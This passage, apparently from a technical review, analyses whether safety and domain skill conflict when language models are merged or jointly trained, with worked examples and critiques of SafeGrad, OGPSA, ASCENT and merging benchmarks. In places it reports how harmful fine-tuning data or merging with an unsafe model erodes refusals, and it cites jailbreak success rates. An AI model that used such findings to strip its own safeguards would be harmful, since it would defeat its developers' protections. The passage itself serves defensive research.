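Refusal may also involve more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares activation directions for 11 categories of refusal. Their cosine similarities were typically between 0.4 and 0.6, and some pairs were almost at right angles. Steering a model along any of them still produced a similar trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. These results concern activations, so they do not directly show how the weights are organised, but they make it less surprising that a subspace from one uncensored model missed the changes in others.

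Separation can also appear among individual weights. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for weights that help a model produce harmful answers but matter little for ordinary tasks. Setting the selected weights, 0.0005% to 0.001% of the total, to zero sharply reduced harmful answers, even under attacks that bypass refusals. These weights had almost no overlap with those that matter for trivia questions. General abilities mostly survived, although the models refused more harmless requests and followed instructions less well. The same procedure could not isolate factual knowledge, so it does not find a separate set of weights for every ability. Further fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers, which again suggests that models can produce them in other ways.

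For merging, the evidence rules out the simplest version of each position. In Ma and colleagues' models, most skill updates barely change the weights along the directions that control refusals, so those directions are unlikely to cause conflict with mathematics or medicine. But protecting them does not prevent all damage, and nobody has shown that a skill can work without the changes that cause the remaining damage. In the example, whether the conflict is real depends on why h fell. If the drop was an accident of training, a better update would keep both the skill and the refusals, as in Case 2. If the skill needs a weaker signal on the same requests, for example because a medical model must be able to discuss poisons, part of the conflict is real. Measuring where an update lies cannot distinguish these possibilities, because it does not show how well the model could perform the task with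 h held at 1.

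## Whether gradient surgery and joint training remove the conflict

Training a model for a skill and for safety at the same time is one way to test whether the skill needs the weight changes that damage safety. Merging combines updates from two finished training runs, neither of which could correct for the harm it did to the other objective. Joint training computes both losses at every step, so it can correct damage as soon as it appears. In Case 2 above, joint training on the sum of the two losses would avoid the needless drift and end at (1, 1), where both losses are zero. In Case 3, it would end at x = 0, a point on the front.

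If joint training produces a model that is safer and more skilled than any merge, the merging curve overstated the conflict.

### Training on a weighted sum

Scalarization trains a model to minimise

w · safety loss + (1 − w) · domain loss,

where w is a fixed number between 0 and 1. A model that reaches this minimum is Pareto optimal, because any model that dominated it would have a smaller weighted sum. Developers can also set w through the training data. As Xin and colleagues point out, drawing a share w of the examples from one task gives the same expected loss as weighting that task by w. Trying many data mixtures is therefore a way of sweeping w. The mixture with 15% safety data that Aakanksha and colleagues trained is one point in such a sweep.

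A sweep finds the whole front if both losses are convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on a loss's graph never passes below the graph. Neural network losses are not convex, so a sweep may miss parts of their front. On a plot of the two losses, all models with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line. Minimising the sum moves this line towards the origin until it touches the last attainable model. If the middle of the front bulges away from the origin (a concave front), the line always stops at a point near one of the ends.

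A model with a single weight x shows how much scalarization can miss. Let the losses be

safety loss = 1 − e^(−(x − 1)²)

domain loss = 1 − e^(−(x + 1)²).

Every x from −1 to 1 is Pareto optimal. At x = 0 both losses are 0.63, while at x = 1 the safety loss is 0 and the domain loss is 0.98. With weights of 0.5 each, the weighted sum is 0.63 at x = 0 and 0.49 at x = 1, so scalarization ranks the lopsided model above the balanced one. For any weight w, the minimum lies within 0.05 of 1 or −1.

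*Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (Lin, Zhen and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated the problem on a synthetic example with a concave front. Scalarization, run 100 times with random weights, could not cover the front.

Merging does not have this difficulty in the one-weight example. Averaging the models at x = 1 and x = −1 gives x = 0, and changing the proportions gives every other point between them. Merging can therefore reach trade-offs that scalarization cannot. However, points in the middle of a concave front are worse on average than choosing between the end models at random. A developer who kept both end models and sent each request to one of them with equal probability would have an average loss of 0.49 on each objective, compared with 0.63 for the merged model at x = 0.

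### Changing the gradients during training

Other methods adjust the balance at every step instead of fixing w in advance. Suppose the safety loss is ½x², the domain loss is (x − y)², and training has reached (x, y) = (1, 2). The safety gradient is s = (1, 0) and the domain gradient is d = (−2, 2). Their inner product is −2, so they conflict. Their sum is (−1, 2), and a step in the opposite direction increases x, which makes the model less safe.

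The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) finds a direction that lowers both losses whenever one exists. For two objectives, it uses the shortest vector on the line segment between the two gradients. Here that vector is (0.31, 0.46), and a small step in the opposite direction lowers both losses at the same rate. MGDA stops when the shortest vector is zero, so it can settle at x = 0 in the one-weight example, where the two gradients cancel.

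MGDA gives the developer little control over the balance it reaches. In ten runs on Lin and colleagues' synthetic example, it found only points in the middle of the front. Their method, Pareto MTL, divides the plot of the two losses into sectors and confines each run to one sector. Ten runs produced models spread widely along the front.

PCGrad is a widely used form of gradient surgery. When the inner product is negative, it removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other:

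d′ = d − (d·s / ‖s‖²) s = (−2, 2) + 2 · (1, 0) = (0, 2)

s′ = s − (s·d / ‖d‖²) d = (1, 0) + ¼ · (−2, 2) = (0.5, 0.5).

The update is their sum, (0.5, 2.5), and a small step against it lowers both losses.

Two objectives can be compatible even when their gradients have a negative inner product. In this example, the model (0, 0) has zero loss on both objectives. Ordinary training on the plain sum of the losses would reach it from (1, 2) if the steps were small, even though the inner product stays negative throughout. Safety would get worse at first and then recover.

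The angle between the gradients is more informative than the sign of their inner product. On a Pareto front, two nonzero gradients must point in opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −1, because otherwise some small step would improve both losses. At (1, 2) the cosine is −0.71, so a small step can still improve both.

### Which objective each safety method protects

Researchers have adapted gradient surgery to safety in several ways. The table applies the main rules to the example above and shows how much each loss changes per unit of step size, for very small steps.

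| Rule | Update | Safety loss | Domain loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (−1, 2) | rises by 1 | falls by 6 |
| MGDA | (0.31, 0.46) | falls by 0.31 | falls by 0.31 |
| PCGrad | (0.5, 2.5) | falls by 0.5 | falls by 4 |
| Project d, then add s | (1, 2) | falls by 1 | falls by 2 |
| Project s, then add d | (−1.5, 2.5) | rises by 1.5 | falls by 8 |
| Project s and use it alone | (0.5, 0.5) | falls by 0.5 | no change |

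*SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses projection to remove the part of the user-task gradient that opposes the safety gradient, then adds the full safety gradient. The safety loss therefore falls as fast as it would without the user's data, and the conflict slows only progress on the user's task.

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one behind *SAVeR²*) has the opposite aim of making a capable model safer without damaging its general abilities. Its method, OGPSA, computes reference gradients on small samples of general data, removes the part of the safety gradient that lies in their span, and updates the model with only what remains. Unlike PCGrad, it removes this part even when the gradients agree, so it also discards changes that would have improved general ability.

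In *NeuronGuard*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) randomly choose which gradient to project at each conflict and add the other unchanged. They argue that this prevents the objectives from working against each other, but the example shows that it can fail, because each step protects only the objective whose gradient is left unchanged. When the method projects the safety gradient, the domain gradient keeps the part that harms safety, and the safety loss rises even faster than with the plain sum.

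Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ASCENT*, weaken the harmful parts of the task update instead of removing them. They use a judge model to estimate how each weight matrix should change to make replies safer, and take the 32 strongest components of that change. A component of the task update that points in the safe direction stays as it is. If its coefficient c is negative, meaning that it makes the model less safe, they replace it with

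c / (1 + λ · v²),

where v is the relative strength of the component and λ sets the amount of damping. Every 16 training steps, they also re-estimate the components and move the weights a short distance in the safe direction.

These protections hold only for small steps because, as Springer and colleagues argued, curvature can still move the weights in harmful directions. They also depend on the data used to compute the reference gradient, so a gradient from factual questions does not protect the ability to follow instructions.

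### What the safety experiments found

Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B on 1,000 examples, mostly film reviews to classify as positive or negative. Between 5% and 25% of the examples were harmful requests with harmful answers. Averaged over these shares, the model gave harmful replies to 49.4% of the test prompts after ordinary fine-tuning. SafeInstr, which mixes 100 safety examples into the data, lowered this to 22.8%, and SafeGrad, with the same number of safety examples, lowered it to 4.0%. Its accuracy on the reviews was 93.7%, compared with 94.3% for ordinary fine-tuning. On school mathematics, SafeGrad was safer than ordinary fine-tuning and more accurate, with 66.2% accuracy compared with 60.0%.

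Surgery is one of three differences between SafeGrad and SafeInstr. Another is that SafeGrad trains the model to match the original model's full output probabilities on the safety prompts, while SafeInstr trains it on safe answers with the ordinary loss. With 20% harmful data, models trained with SafeInstr gave harmful replies to 32.7% of the prompts. For models trained with SafeGrad, the rate was 11.7% with the ordinary loss and 4.4% with the matching loss.

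The remaining difference is the weight on safety. SafeInstr draws about one example in eleven from the safety data, whereas SafeGrad adds a full safety gradient at every step. Yi and colleagues measured a cosine of −0.05 between the two gradients when a quarter of the data was harmful. If both gradients were equally long and had full weight, the safety loss would fall at a rate of 1 with surgery and 0.95 without it. With a tenth of the weight on safety and no surgery, the rate would be only 0.05. Most of SafeGrad's advantage would then come from the greater weight on safety. Surgery matters more if the user's gradient is much longer, as it probably is early in training, when the model still matches the original and the matching loss is close to zero.

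The same measurements suggest that the conflict came from the harmful examples rather than the skill itself. The cosine was 0.02 with no harmful examples in the data and fell steadily as their share grew, reaching −0.16 when all the data were harmful. SafeGrad mainly stops a model from learning harmful answers, which is useful for a provider but provides little evidence about whether safety conflicts with classifying film reviews.

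Sun and colleagues address the question about merging more directly, because they compared OGPSA with a merge. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 harmful requests paired with refusals, and computed the reference gradients from 200 examples of helpful answers and 200 of truthful ones. The merge averages the original weights with those of the ordinary safety-trained model. In the table, StrongREJECT scores safety under two kinds of jailbreak, WildChat is the share of toxic requests refused, IFEval measures instruction following and SimpleQA measures factual knowledge. Higher is better on every measure.

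| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | StrongREJECT | WildChat | IFEval | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.8 | 16.0 | 64.3 | 3.3 |
| Safety training | 90.5 | 64.2 | 57.3 | 0.8 |
| Merge with the original | 66.7 | 45.6 | 61.7 | 2.2 |
| General data mixed in | 70.4 | 26.6 | 53.4 | 3.5 |
| OGPSA | 87.4 | 57.6 | 63.0 | 3.6 |

OGPSA beats the merge on all four scores. Sun and colleagues show only one merge, but the original and safety-trained models are the ends of the same merging curve. If scores changed linearly between these three points, a merge as safe as OGPSA on StrongREJECT would score about 58 on IFEval, five points less than OGPSA. For Qwen, the merging curve therefore probably makes the conflict look larger than it is. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, by the same calculation, OGPSA leads by only two points, about the sampling error of a 541-prompt test.

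OGPSA recovered most of the lost abilities but was slightly less safe than ordinary safety training on both StrongREJECT and WildChat, so it did not remove the trade-off completely. It did better when Sun and colleagues trained Qwen with DPO, improving all four safety scores and four of the six general ones, while the other two fell by less than a point. They used only the harmful prompts of XSTest, so they did not measure over-refusal, which is a risk after training on 10,000 refusals.

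In the DPO experiments, the model scored 3.4 on SimpleQA when Sun and colleagues recomputed the reference gradients every five steps, and 1.5 when they computed them only once. The directions that protect an ability at the start of training evidently soon stop protecting it.

Gao and colleagues report the largest effect of surgery, but it is the hardest to interpret. Their safety training switches off the neurons that matter most for refusals and teaches the model to refuse without them. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct jointly on this and the film-review task. Accuracy was 59% with the plain sum of the two losses, 66% when they projected both gradients and 92% when they projected one chosen at random. Guessing would give about 50%, so the model trained on the plain sum had learned almost nothing about the task. It was also less safe, with attack success rates of 10% to 15% under five jailbreak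 methods, compared with at most 1% for the model with 92% accuracy. Its worse results on both measures suggest failed training more than a trade-off.

The random rule's success is surprising because its average update is exactly halfway between the plain sum and the update that projects both gradients:

½(s + d′) + ½(s′ + d) = ½(s + d) + ½(s′ + d′).

Both of those alternatives failed, so it is hard to see why a random choice with the same average would work so well. The way the optimiser responds to random changes may explain part of it, but differences in tuning seem a more likely explanation, because Gao and colleagues varied the weight on the safety loss (from 0.5 to 2) only for the full method.

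They also found negative inner products in a large fraction of the training steps, even though the film reviews were harmless. This does not necessarily contradict Yi and colleagues' cosine of 0.02. Each step uses a small random batch, so the gradients of two unrelated objectives would have a negative inner product about half the time. The safety objectives also differ. Learning to refuse without the usual neurons requires larger changes than continuing to behave like the original model.

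Qi and colleagues make the strongest claim, that fine-tuning can improve safety and skill together. They tested ASCENT on four models and four tasks, and in all sixteen combinations the fine-tuned model was safer and better at the task than the original. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on school mathematics, the scores were as follows.

| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GSM8K accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
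| Original | 82.4% | 24.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 86.0% | 29.0% |
| Safety steps and ordinary fine-tuning | 79.6% | 18.0% |
| ASCENT | 86.6% | 9.5% |

The safety gain also held up under stronger attacks. Qi and colleagues ran four jailbreak methods separately against each model after the mathematics training, and also tested a further set of harmful prompts. The average attack success rate across all of these was 10.5%, down from 44.8% for the original models.

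The third row of the table shows a control that uses the same safety steps as ASCENT but does not damp the task updates. Without damping, the safety steps lowered accuracy by more than six points compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Damping apparently restored all of the lost accuracy and also made the model safer.

The formula doesn't explain such a large recovery. Qi and colleagues set λ to 1, and the values of v² for the 32 components sum to 1. Damping therefore reduces a harmful component by at most half, and by only about 3% if all the components are equally strong. Damping also only subtracts from the task update, so it should slightly lower accuracy while improving safety. The gain of seven points is too large to be sampling error on 500 test questions, and its cause remains unclear.

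If the scores are right, the ordinary fine-tuned model was far from the Pareto front. But Qi and colleagues did not test for over-refusal. Their safety steps push the model towards replies that a judge rates as safe, so some of the improvement may have come from the model refusing too much.

### Comparison with a well-chosen mixture

Gradient surgery is similar to scalarization. With two objectives, PCGrad, SafeGrad and OGPSA each only set how much weight each objective gets in the next step. In the two-weight example, PCGrad's update is 3s + 1.25d, SafeGrad's is 3s + d, and OGPSA's is s + 0.25d, which is safety training with a little general data mixed in. If the weighting stays roughly constant during training, a fixed mixture of the data should work just as well. ASCENT is an exception because it treats parts of the same update differently.

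Xin and colleagues found that fixed data mixtures worked as well as gradient surgery in translation. They trained small models to translate from English into French and one other language, which was Chinese, German or Romanian. For each pair, they trained 54 models, using nine data mixtures and six learning rates, and compared the best of them with MGDA, PCGrad and several similar methods. For Chinese and German, every method ended on the trade-off front already found with fixed mixtures, because the methods' implicit task weights barely changed in most training runs.

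Xin and colleagues chose small models to make the tasks compete more, which should have favoured the specialised methods. Results were similar on two image data sets. On street scenes, scalarization produced the models on the Pareto front. On face photographs, it matched the other methods, and tuning the learning rate and weight decay mattered more than the choice of method.

The Romanian results are especially relevant to safety training because safety data are often as scarce as the Romanian data were. There were about 600,000 Romanian examples and 41 million French ones. On the training data, mixtures that lowered the loss for one language raised it for the other. On test data this trade-off vanished, and one mixture of about 30 to 70 was best for both languages. The specialised methods settled near equal weights and did clearly worse. With so few Romanian examples, the amount of overfitting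 largely determined the test scores. Safety and skill might likewise conflict during training without any need to give up safety for skill in use.

Xin and colleagues also improved the trade-off by making the Chinese–French models two to four times deeper, which moved the whole front towards lower losses for both languages. The deepest model still trained slightly faster than the original model did with MGDA, which computes a separate gradient for each task. At least part of the conflict therefore came from limited capacity, and a front measured on one model may not hold for a larger one.

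The theoretical objection is that scalarization cannot reach the concave parts of a front, whatever weights a developer chooses. Xin and colleagues' theorem covers only convex losses, and their experiments show that this limitation did not matter for the tasks they studied. Whether it matters for safety is unknown, though it does not matter in the earlier dual-use example, where p is the probability of refusal. Minimising w · (−ln p) + (1 − w) · (−ln(1 − p)) gives p = w, so varying w reaches every point on that front.

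The length of training is another reason for caution, because the guarantee for scalarization applies to a model that has reached the minimum of the weighted sum. Xin and colleagues trained for about 400,000 to 530,000 steps, whereas Qi and colleagues trained for only 80. A short run stops well before the minimum, so its result depends on the path training takes, and gradient surgery might lead to a better stopping point than any fixed mixture.

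Varying the data mixture would test this directly, but none of the four safety studies does so in its main comparisons. Yi and colleagues tried one mixture, with 100 safety examples for every 1,000 from the user, although they varied SafeGrad's safety weight from 0.5 to 100. Sun and colleagues also tried only one, with equal amounts of safety and general data. The model trained on that mixture scored even lower on IFEval than the one trained on safety data alone, so the general data may have been a poor match for that test. Gao and colleagues tested the plain sum at a single weight, and Qi and colleagues did not mix safety examples into the task data.

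The experiments therefore do not establish that surgery is better than a good mixture. This matters less for merging, because even if a tuned mixture matched OGPSA on Qwen, training would still have reached a model that the simple merge probably could not. OGPSA also produces an ordinary weight update, which a developer could use as a safety vector. A better-trained update may then remove some of the conflict in a merging curve, even if the merging method stays the same.

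## Whether merging methods trace different curves or different points on one curve

Studies of merging usually report one model per method, with one safety score and one utility score. Suppose method A gives 80% safe replies and 60% accuracy, while method B gives 70% of each. Both models could lie on a single curve, along which accuracy falls by one point for every point of safety gained. The methods would then be equally good, and their developers would have chosen different points on it. But B might give 80% safe replies and 68% accuracy with a larger safety coefficient, in which case B has the better curve. The two reported models are consistent with both possibilities, so finding out which is true requires a third model, merged with method B to give 80% safe replies.

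If model A beats model B on both safety and utility, the two cannot lie on one curve that slopes downwards throughout. They can still come from the same method, because real curves sometimes turn back. In Case 1, doubling the safety coefficient made the model less safe without adding any skill. A model that loses on both scores may therefore have a badly chosen coefficient rather than a worse method.

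Coefficients are also hard to compare between methods. Hitit and colleagues added every update at full strength for task arithmetic. But when they merged 12 models with TIES, their settings scaled each change that remained after trimming to 1/120 of its trained strength, so their results are weak evidence of how TIES would perform at other settings.

### Mixing data against merging models

In 2024, Aakanksha and colleagues concluded that merging a general model with a safety model works better than training one model on mixed data. The table compares their results for supervised fine-tuning with the DPO results given earlier. Each cell shows the percentage reduction in harmful outputs, then the percentage win rate on general prompts. An asterisk marks models that no other model in the column dominates.

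| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| General data only | 41.4 / 70.0 | 39.2 / 70.7 |
| Mixture, 15% safety data | 56.6 / 67.4 | 54.7 / 71.0 |
| Safety data only | 64.4 / 64.8 * | 68.2 / 75.0 * |
| Averaging merge | 49.1 / 76.0 * | 48.6 / 75.0 |
| SLERP merge | 58.2 / 72.6 * | 57.8 / 78.0 * |
| TIES merge | 45.2 / 74.9 | 65.1 / 63.6 |
| DARE-TIES merge | 56.1 / 70.0 | 55.9 / 78.5 * |

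SLERP is the only merge with an asterisk in both columns. TIES produced the least safe merge after supervised fine-tuning but the safest after DPO, and its win rate fell from second highest to lowest. So a ranking of the methods based on one column would be wrong for the other.

The arc that SLERP follows probably explains little of its lead over averaging. Two fine-tuned versions of one model have nearly parallel weight vectors, so the midpoint of SLERP's arc is almost the same as their average. Even at an angle of 0.1 radians, or about six degrees, the midpoint multiplies each model's weights by 0.5006, compared with 0.5 for the average. Aakanksha and colleagues also let each model's share vary from layer to layer in every method except averaging. The nine-point difference in safety between the two merges therefore more likely comes from this variation or from a different overall balance.

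The averaging merges in the table may not be typical of averaging either. When Aakanksha and colleagues varied the safety model's share to draw their curve, a share of 0.3 already made the merge safer than the 15% mixture. The averaging merges in the table are six to eight points less safe than that mixture. The search for the best shares covered only 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1, so the two results are hard to reconcile.

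The comparison with mixing was uneven because the study searched over five values for merging but used only one ratio for the mixing baseline. Aakanksha and colleagues judged the overall balance by averaging a model's gains on the two scores relative to the 15% mixture. SLERP after DPO gained 5.1 points, more than any other merge. The model trained only on safety data, which is a mixture with a 100% safety share, gained 8.8, so the best mixture beat every merge on the study's own measure. A ratio between 15% and 100% might have done even better.

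After supervised fine-tuning, merging looks better when the methods are compared at equal safety. The three mixtures trace a rough curve, and straight lines between them estimate the win rate a mixture would have at a given level of safety. At equal safety, the averaging merge's win rate is about 7 points higher than the mixtures'. SLERP and TIES lead by nearly 6 points, and DARE-TIES leads by 2.5, which could be chance. TIES had looked bad next to the 15% mixture because it was 11 points less safe, but this mostly reflected a different position on the trade-off between safety and win rate. Merging probably has the better curve here, but for DPO the claim that merging beats mixing is unproven.

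The results behind these averages also differ widely between the six languages. In English, the 15% mixture was safer than all four merges under both kinds of training, though most of the merges had higher win rates. In Hindi, the supervised SLERP merge cut harmful outputs by 65.1% and won 64.5% of comparisons, compared with 51.4% and 56.0% for its safety parent.

In a better-matched experiment, Aakanksha and colleagues trained a separate model for each of six languages and merged them with TIES. The merged model reduced harmful outputs by up to 6.6 points more than a single model trained on all six languages, and its win rate was up to 3.8 points higher. All the models were trained with 15% safety data, so the gain is less likely to reflect a different point on the same curve.

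### When the choice of method matters

In SkillSafe-Bench, the benchmark of 120 merged models described earlier, Ma and colleagues found that the attack success rates of the four merging methods differed by at most 3.5 percentage points at any given coefficient. Changing the coefficient had a much larger effect. When they merged the uncensored model into Qwen, raising the coefficient from 0.2 to 1.0 increased the attack success rate from about 25% to about 61%, whichever method they used.

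This agreement follows largely from the design, because each merge added only one update to the model it came from. With a single update, TIES has no sign conflicts to resolve, and averaging and task arithmetic should produce the same weights. The published rates for averaging and task arithmetic still differ by up to 2.6 points, presumably because of rounding or small differences in how the models generated text, so the largest gap between any two methods is not much bigger than the noise. The experiment does show that trimming an update, or randomly thinning it, hardly changes its effect on refusals.

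*ReasonAny*, by Yang, Qian and colleagues (2026), reports much larger differences. A different team wrote *A Broader Look at Model Merging*. Yang, Qian and colleagues merged safety-tuned chat models with reasoning models that DeepSeek had distilled from its R1 model. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K in percent, then perplexity, for four pairs of parent models. Their own method, also called ReasonAny, keeps the 5% of the reasoning update's entries with the smallest gradients and the 5% of the safety update's entries with the largest, and drops any weight in both sets.

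| Model | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B | Qwen 32B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety parent | 69.4 / 9.3 | 75.7 / 6.6 | 83.0 / 6.2 | 57.5 / 8.8 |
| Reasoning parent | 87.2 / 31.3 | 86.4 / 10.6 | 94.9 / 8.1 | 85.1 / 15.0 |
| Averaging | 50.4 / 45.6 | 50.6 / 6.4 | 82.3 / 6.7 | 75.3 / 10.2 |
| Task arithmetic | 62.2 / 26.0 | 82.0 / 6.1 | 78.4 / 6.3 | 63.2 / 8.5 |
| TIES | 0.8 / 2,420 | 79.8 / 6.8 | 91.5 / 7.3 | 49.7 / 12.6 |
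| DARE | 0.5 / 505,970 | 64.9 / 6.3 | 87.9 / 7.0 | 0.5 / 10.6 |
| ReasonAny | 86.3 / 9.3 | 85.4 / 6.1 | 91.5 / 6.1 | 77.8 / 8.8 |

Merging the 7B models with TIES or DARE produced models that could not write coherent text. The DARE merge had a 0% attack success rate on HarmBench because it no longer produced anything harmful or useful. A search for non-dominated models based only on scores would therefore place it on the Pareto front as the safest model in the comparison.

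The size of the updates is a plausible cause. Because DARE scales up the entries it keeps, the average squared length of the thinned update, with merge coefficient λ and a dropped share p, is

λ²‖τ‖² / (1 − p).

Yang and colleagues used λ = 0.3 and p = 0.9. At those values, DARE's thinned update is about 0.95 times as long as the full update, while task arithmetic with the same coefficient moves the weights 0.3 times that length. The extra movement is random error. If the loss is roughly quadratic around the intended merge, the damage from this error grows with the square of the update's length. DARE can then match task arithmetic on a small update but severely damage the model on a large one at the same settings.

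The 7B reasoning model very likely has a large update. DeepSeek built it from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had long additional pre-training on mathematics after branching off from the general Qwen2.5-7B. The 14B, 32B and Llama versions started from general models. Yang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B as the common base for the 7B merges, so the reasoning update included all of that additional pre-training. This fits Yu and colleagues' earlier finding that DARE fails after continued pre-training. He, Zeng and colleagues (2025) mention a similar case in *MergeBench*, where merging CodeLlama with the chat version of Llama 2 badly degraded performance although both descend from Llama 2.

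Yang and colleagues argue instead that the merges collapsed because reasoning depends on weights with small gradients, which methods that favour large changes tend to discard. But they found the same gradient pattern in the 14B model, where TIES with the same settings worked reasonably well. Distance from the base model better explains why only the 7B merges collapsed. A finance model merged with the same 7B reasoning model also collapsed under TIES and DARE, which again suggests that the reasoning update was responsible. Still, nobody measured the lengths of these updates, and SkillSafe-Bench also differs in that it merged one update at a time and compared refusals instead of mathematics. A direct test would repeat the 7B merges with updates scaled to the same length as those of the 14B pair.

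Some of the lower GSM8K scores may not reflect lost skill. The Llama merge with DARE scored 0.5% on GSM8K, yet it solved 30.6% of the problems in a harder mathematics test and had normal perplexity. A sample answer from a DARE merge may explain the gap. The model correctly works out that a saleswoman started with 18 vacuum cleaners, then invents a new question and answers that as well. Yang and colleagues label the reply wrong, as would a scoring program that reads the last number.

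The averaging result on the 7B pair is doubtful for another reason. Yang and colleagues report the same GSM8K score, 50.42%, when they average the reasoning model with a medical model. Several other scores match to two decimals across these two sets of merges, which is very unlikely for different models. The perplexities differ, however, and confirm that TIES and DARE collapsed in both sets.

Yang and colleagues also tuned the methods unevenly. They fixed the coefficient at 0.3 for task arithmetic, TIES and DARE, but tried nine combinations of settings for ReasonAny. On the 7B pair, the averaging and task arithmetic merges did worse than the safety parent on both GSM8K and HarmBench. The safety parent is one end of the averaging curve, so that curve contains a better model than the merge reported in the table.

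### One unsafe parent

Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024), in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, showed how a merged model can inherit unsafe behavior from one of its parents. Their results make it unusually easy to separate the effect of the merging method from that of the coefficients. They merged Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which replied safely to 97.9% of harmful prompts, with the biomedical model OpenBioLLM, which did so for 48.3%. A second pair combined Mistral-7B-Instruct (91.5%) with MAmmoTH (64.8%), a model for science and mathematics.

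Hammoud and colleagues chose the coefficients with an evolutionary search, which tries random sets of values, keeps those with the lowest loss and samples new ones nearby. They ran the search once with only domain questions and once with harmful requests and refusals added. The table gives the share of safe replies, then domain accuracy, both in percent.

| Parents and search data | TIES | DARE-TIES | SLERP |
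|---|---|---|---|
| Llama pair, domain only | 79.8 / 73.2 | 80.1 / 73.8 | 86.0 / 74.2 |
| Llama pair, domain and safety | 96.0 / 73.6 | 96.1 / 73.8 | 90.7 / 74.2 |
| Mistral pair, domain only | 61.6 / 52.0 | 60.6 / 51.7 | 71.9 / 52.9 |
| Mistral pair, domain and safety | 78.1 / 54.2 | 78.3 / 54.0 | 77.6 / 54.0 |

With domain data only, the Mistral models merged with TIES and DARE-TIES were less safe than either parent. Adding a third model, for mathematics, made this worse. The TIES merge then gave 49.1% safe replies, while its least safe parent gave 65.0%.

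Adding safety data to the search raised the share of safe replies for TIES by more than 16 points on both pairs and slightly improved accuracy. The method and the parents stayed the same, so the original TIES merges were worse on both measures than other merges TIES could produce. The ranking of the methods also changed. After the domain-only search, SLERP looked safer than TIES by 6 points on the Llama pair and 10 points on the Mistral pair. With safety data, TIES was 5 points safer than SLERP on the Llama pair, and all three methods were within 0.7 points of each other on the Mistral pair.

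Smaller decisions about the search had effects of similar size. On the Llama pair, raising the weight of the domain loss from 0.3 to 1 lowered the share of safe replies for TIES from 96.0% to 88.9% without improving accuracy. Running the search for 200 steps instead of 100 raised safety by 1.3 points and lowered accuracy by 1.4. With only one search per method, it is easy to mistake effects like these for differences between the methods.

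An unsafe parent can make a merged model less safe than the safe parent, whichever of these methods is used. The best Mistral merge in the table gave 78.3% safe replies, 13 points fewer than the safe parent, although it was more accurate than either parent. All three methods gave nearly the same result, which suggests that the limit comes from the parents. But every search used the same balance between the two losses, so putting more weight on safety might have moved all three merges to safer points.

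### Methods compared at their own best settings

The differences between merging methods often shrink when researchers tune each method separately. *CORAM* (2026) reports a separate coefficient sweep for each of its variants, and on one group of tasks most of the tuned variants had average scores between 57.7 and 58.2, though one strict way of masking conflicts did substantially worse. The best coefficients were between 2.2 and 2.5, well above the limit of 1 in many safety studies. This is a reason to check whether those studies stopped too early, though not proof that they did, since coefficients have different meanings in different methods.

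The difference between methods also depends on how many models are merged. *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) compares averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE on models with 32 billion weights. Task arithmetic and TIES had a small lead when merging up to three specialists, but by about eight specialists the losses of all four methods were within roughly 2% of each other. Merging one safety update with one domain update falls at the small end of this range, where the method still makes some difference. None of the nine domains in that experiment tested refusals.

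Even when a merging coefficient is tuned for the best average, that average can hide a trade-off between tasks. In *Joint Null-Space Projection for Data-Free Model Merging* (2026), a study of image classifiers, task arithmetic had its best average over eight tasks at a coefficient of 0.2. Raising the coefficient to 0.5 lowered accuracy by 40 points on one task and 24 on another, but raised it by 6 points on a third. The best shared coefficient was too small for some tasks, so a method that sets a separate coefficient for each task could outperform task arithmetic without combining the updates any better.

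MergeBench, by He and colleagues, is the broadest of these comparisons that includes safety. They trained specialist models in instruction following, mathematics, multilingual understanding, coding and safety from eight versions of Llama and Gemma, and tuned the settings of most merging methods on validation tasks. Localize-and-Stitch, which keeps only a small part of each update, consistently ranked near the top. Task arithmetic and TIES ranked in the middle, and DARE tended to rank lower, especially on larger models. Joint training on all the data did better than merging on the trained skills when the tasks did not conflict and were fairly balanced. This is a further reason to doubt that merging generally beats training on mixed data.

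These rankings average the scores for five skills, so a gain in safety counts the same as a gain in any other skill. *CoMerge* gives separate scores for the Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct merges. Task arithmetic retained about 95% of the specialists' performance on average but only 87% in instruction following. CoMerge, which optimises the merge coefficients using preference data, retained 99.7% on average and scored 3% above the specialist in safety. Its advantage therefore comes from finding better coefficients. On the smaller Gemma-2-2B, CoMerge only tied with the best existing method, at 93.2%.

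## Searching the whole range of merges

The rankings above often depended on coefficients that nobody had tried. A developer can avoid this by mapping the trade-off surface, which means scoring a spread of merges and estimating the scores of the rest. Testing every combination soon becomes impossible, since ten values for each coefficient give 100 merges for two updates and 100 million for eight. Practical methods therefore rely on an assumption about how scores vary between the tested merges.

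### Interpolating between finished models

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, started from the same weights and trained a separate model for each reward (a score for the model's output that training raises). They then averaged the models' weights in different proportions. A user who wants a different balance only has to change the proportions, whereas scalarization needs a new training run for each weighting of the rewards.

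The method works only if the models on the straight path between the trained ones are also good. For two models θ₁ and θ₂, with shares λ₁ and λ₂ that sum to one, Rame and colleagues require every reward R to satisfy

R(λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂) ≥ λ₁R(θ₁) + λ₂R(θ₂).

Each merged model must score at least as well as the average of the two original models' scores, weighted in the same proportions as the merge. This is likely when both models are fine-tuned from the same starting weights, because the models stay close together.

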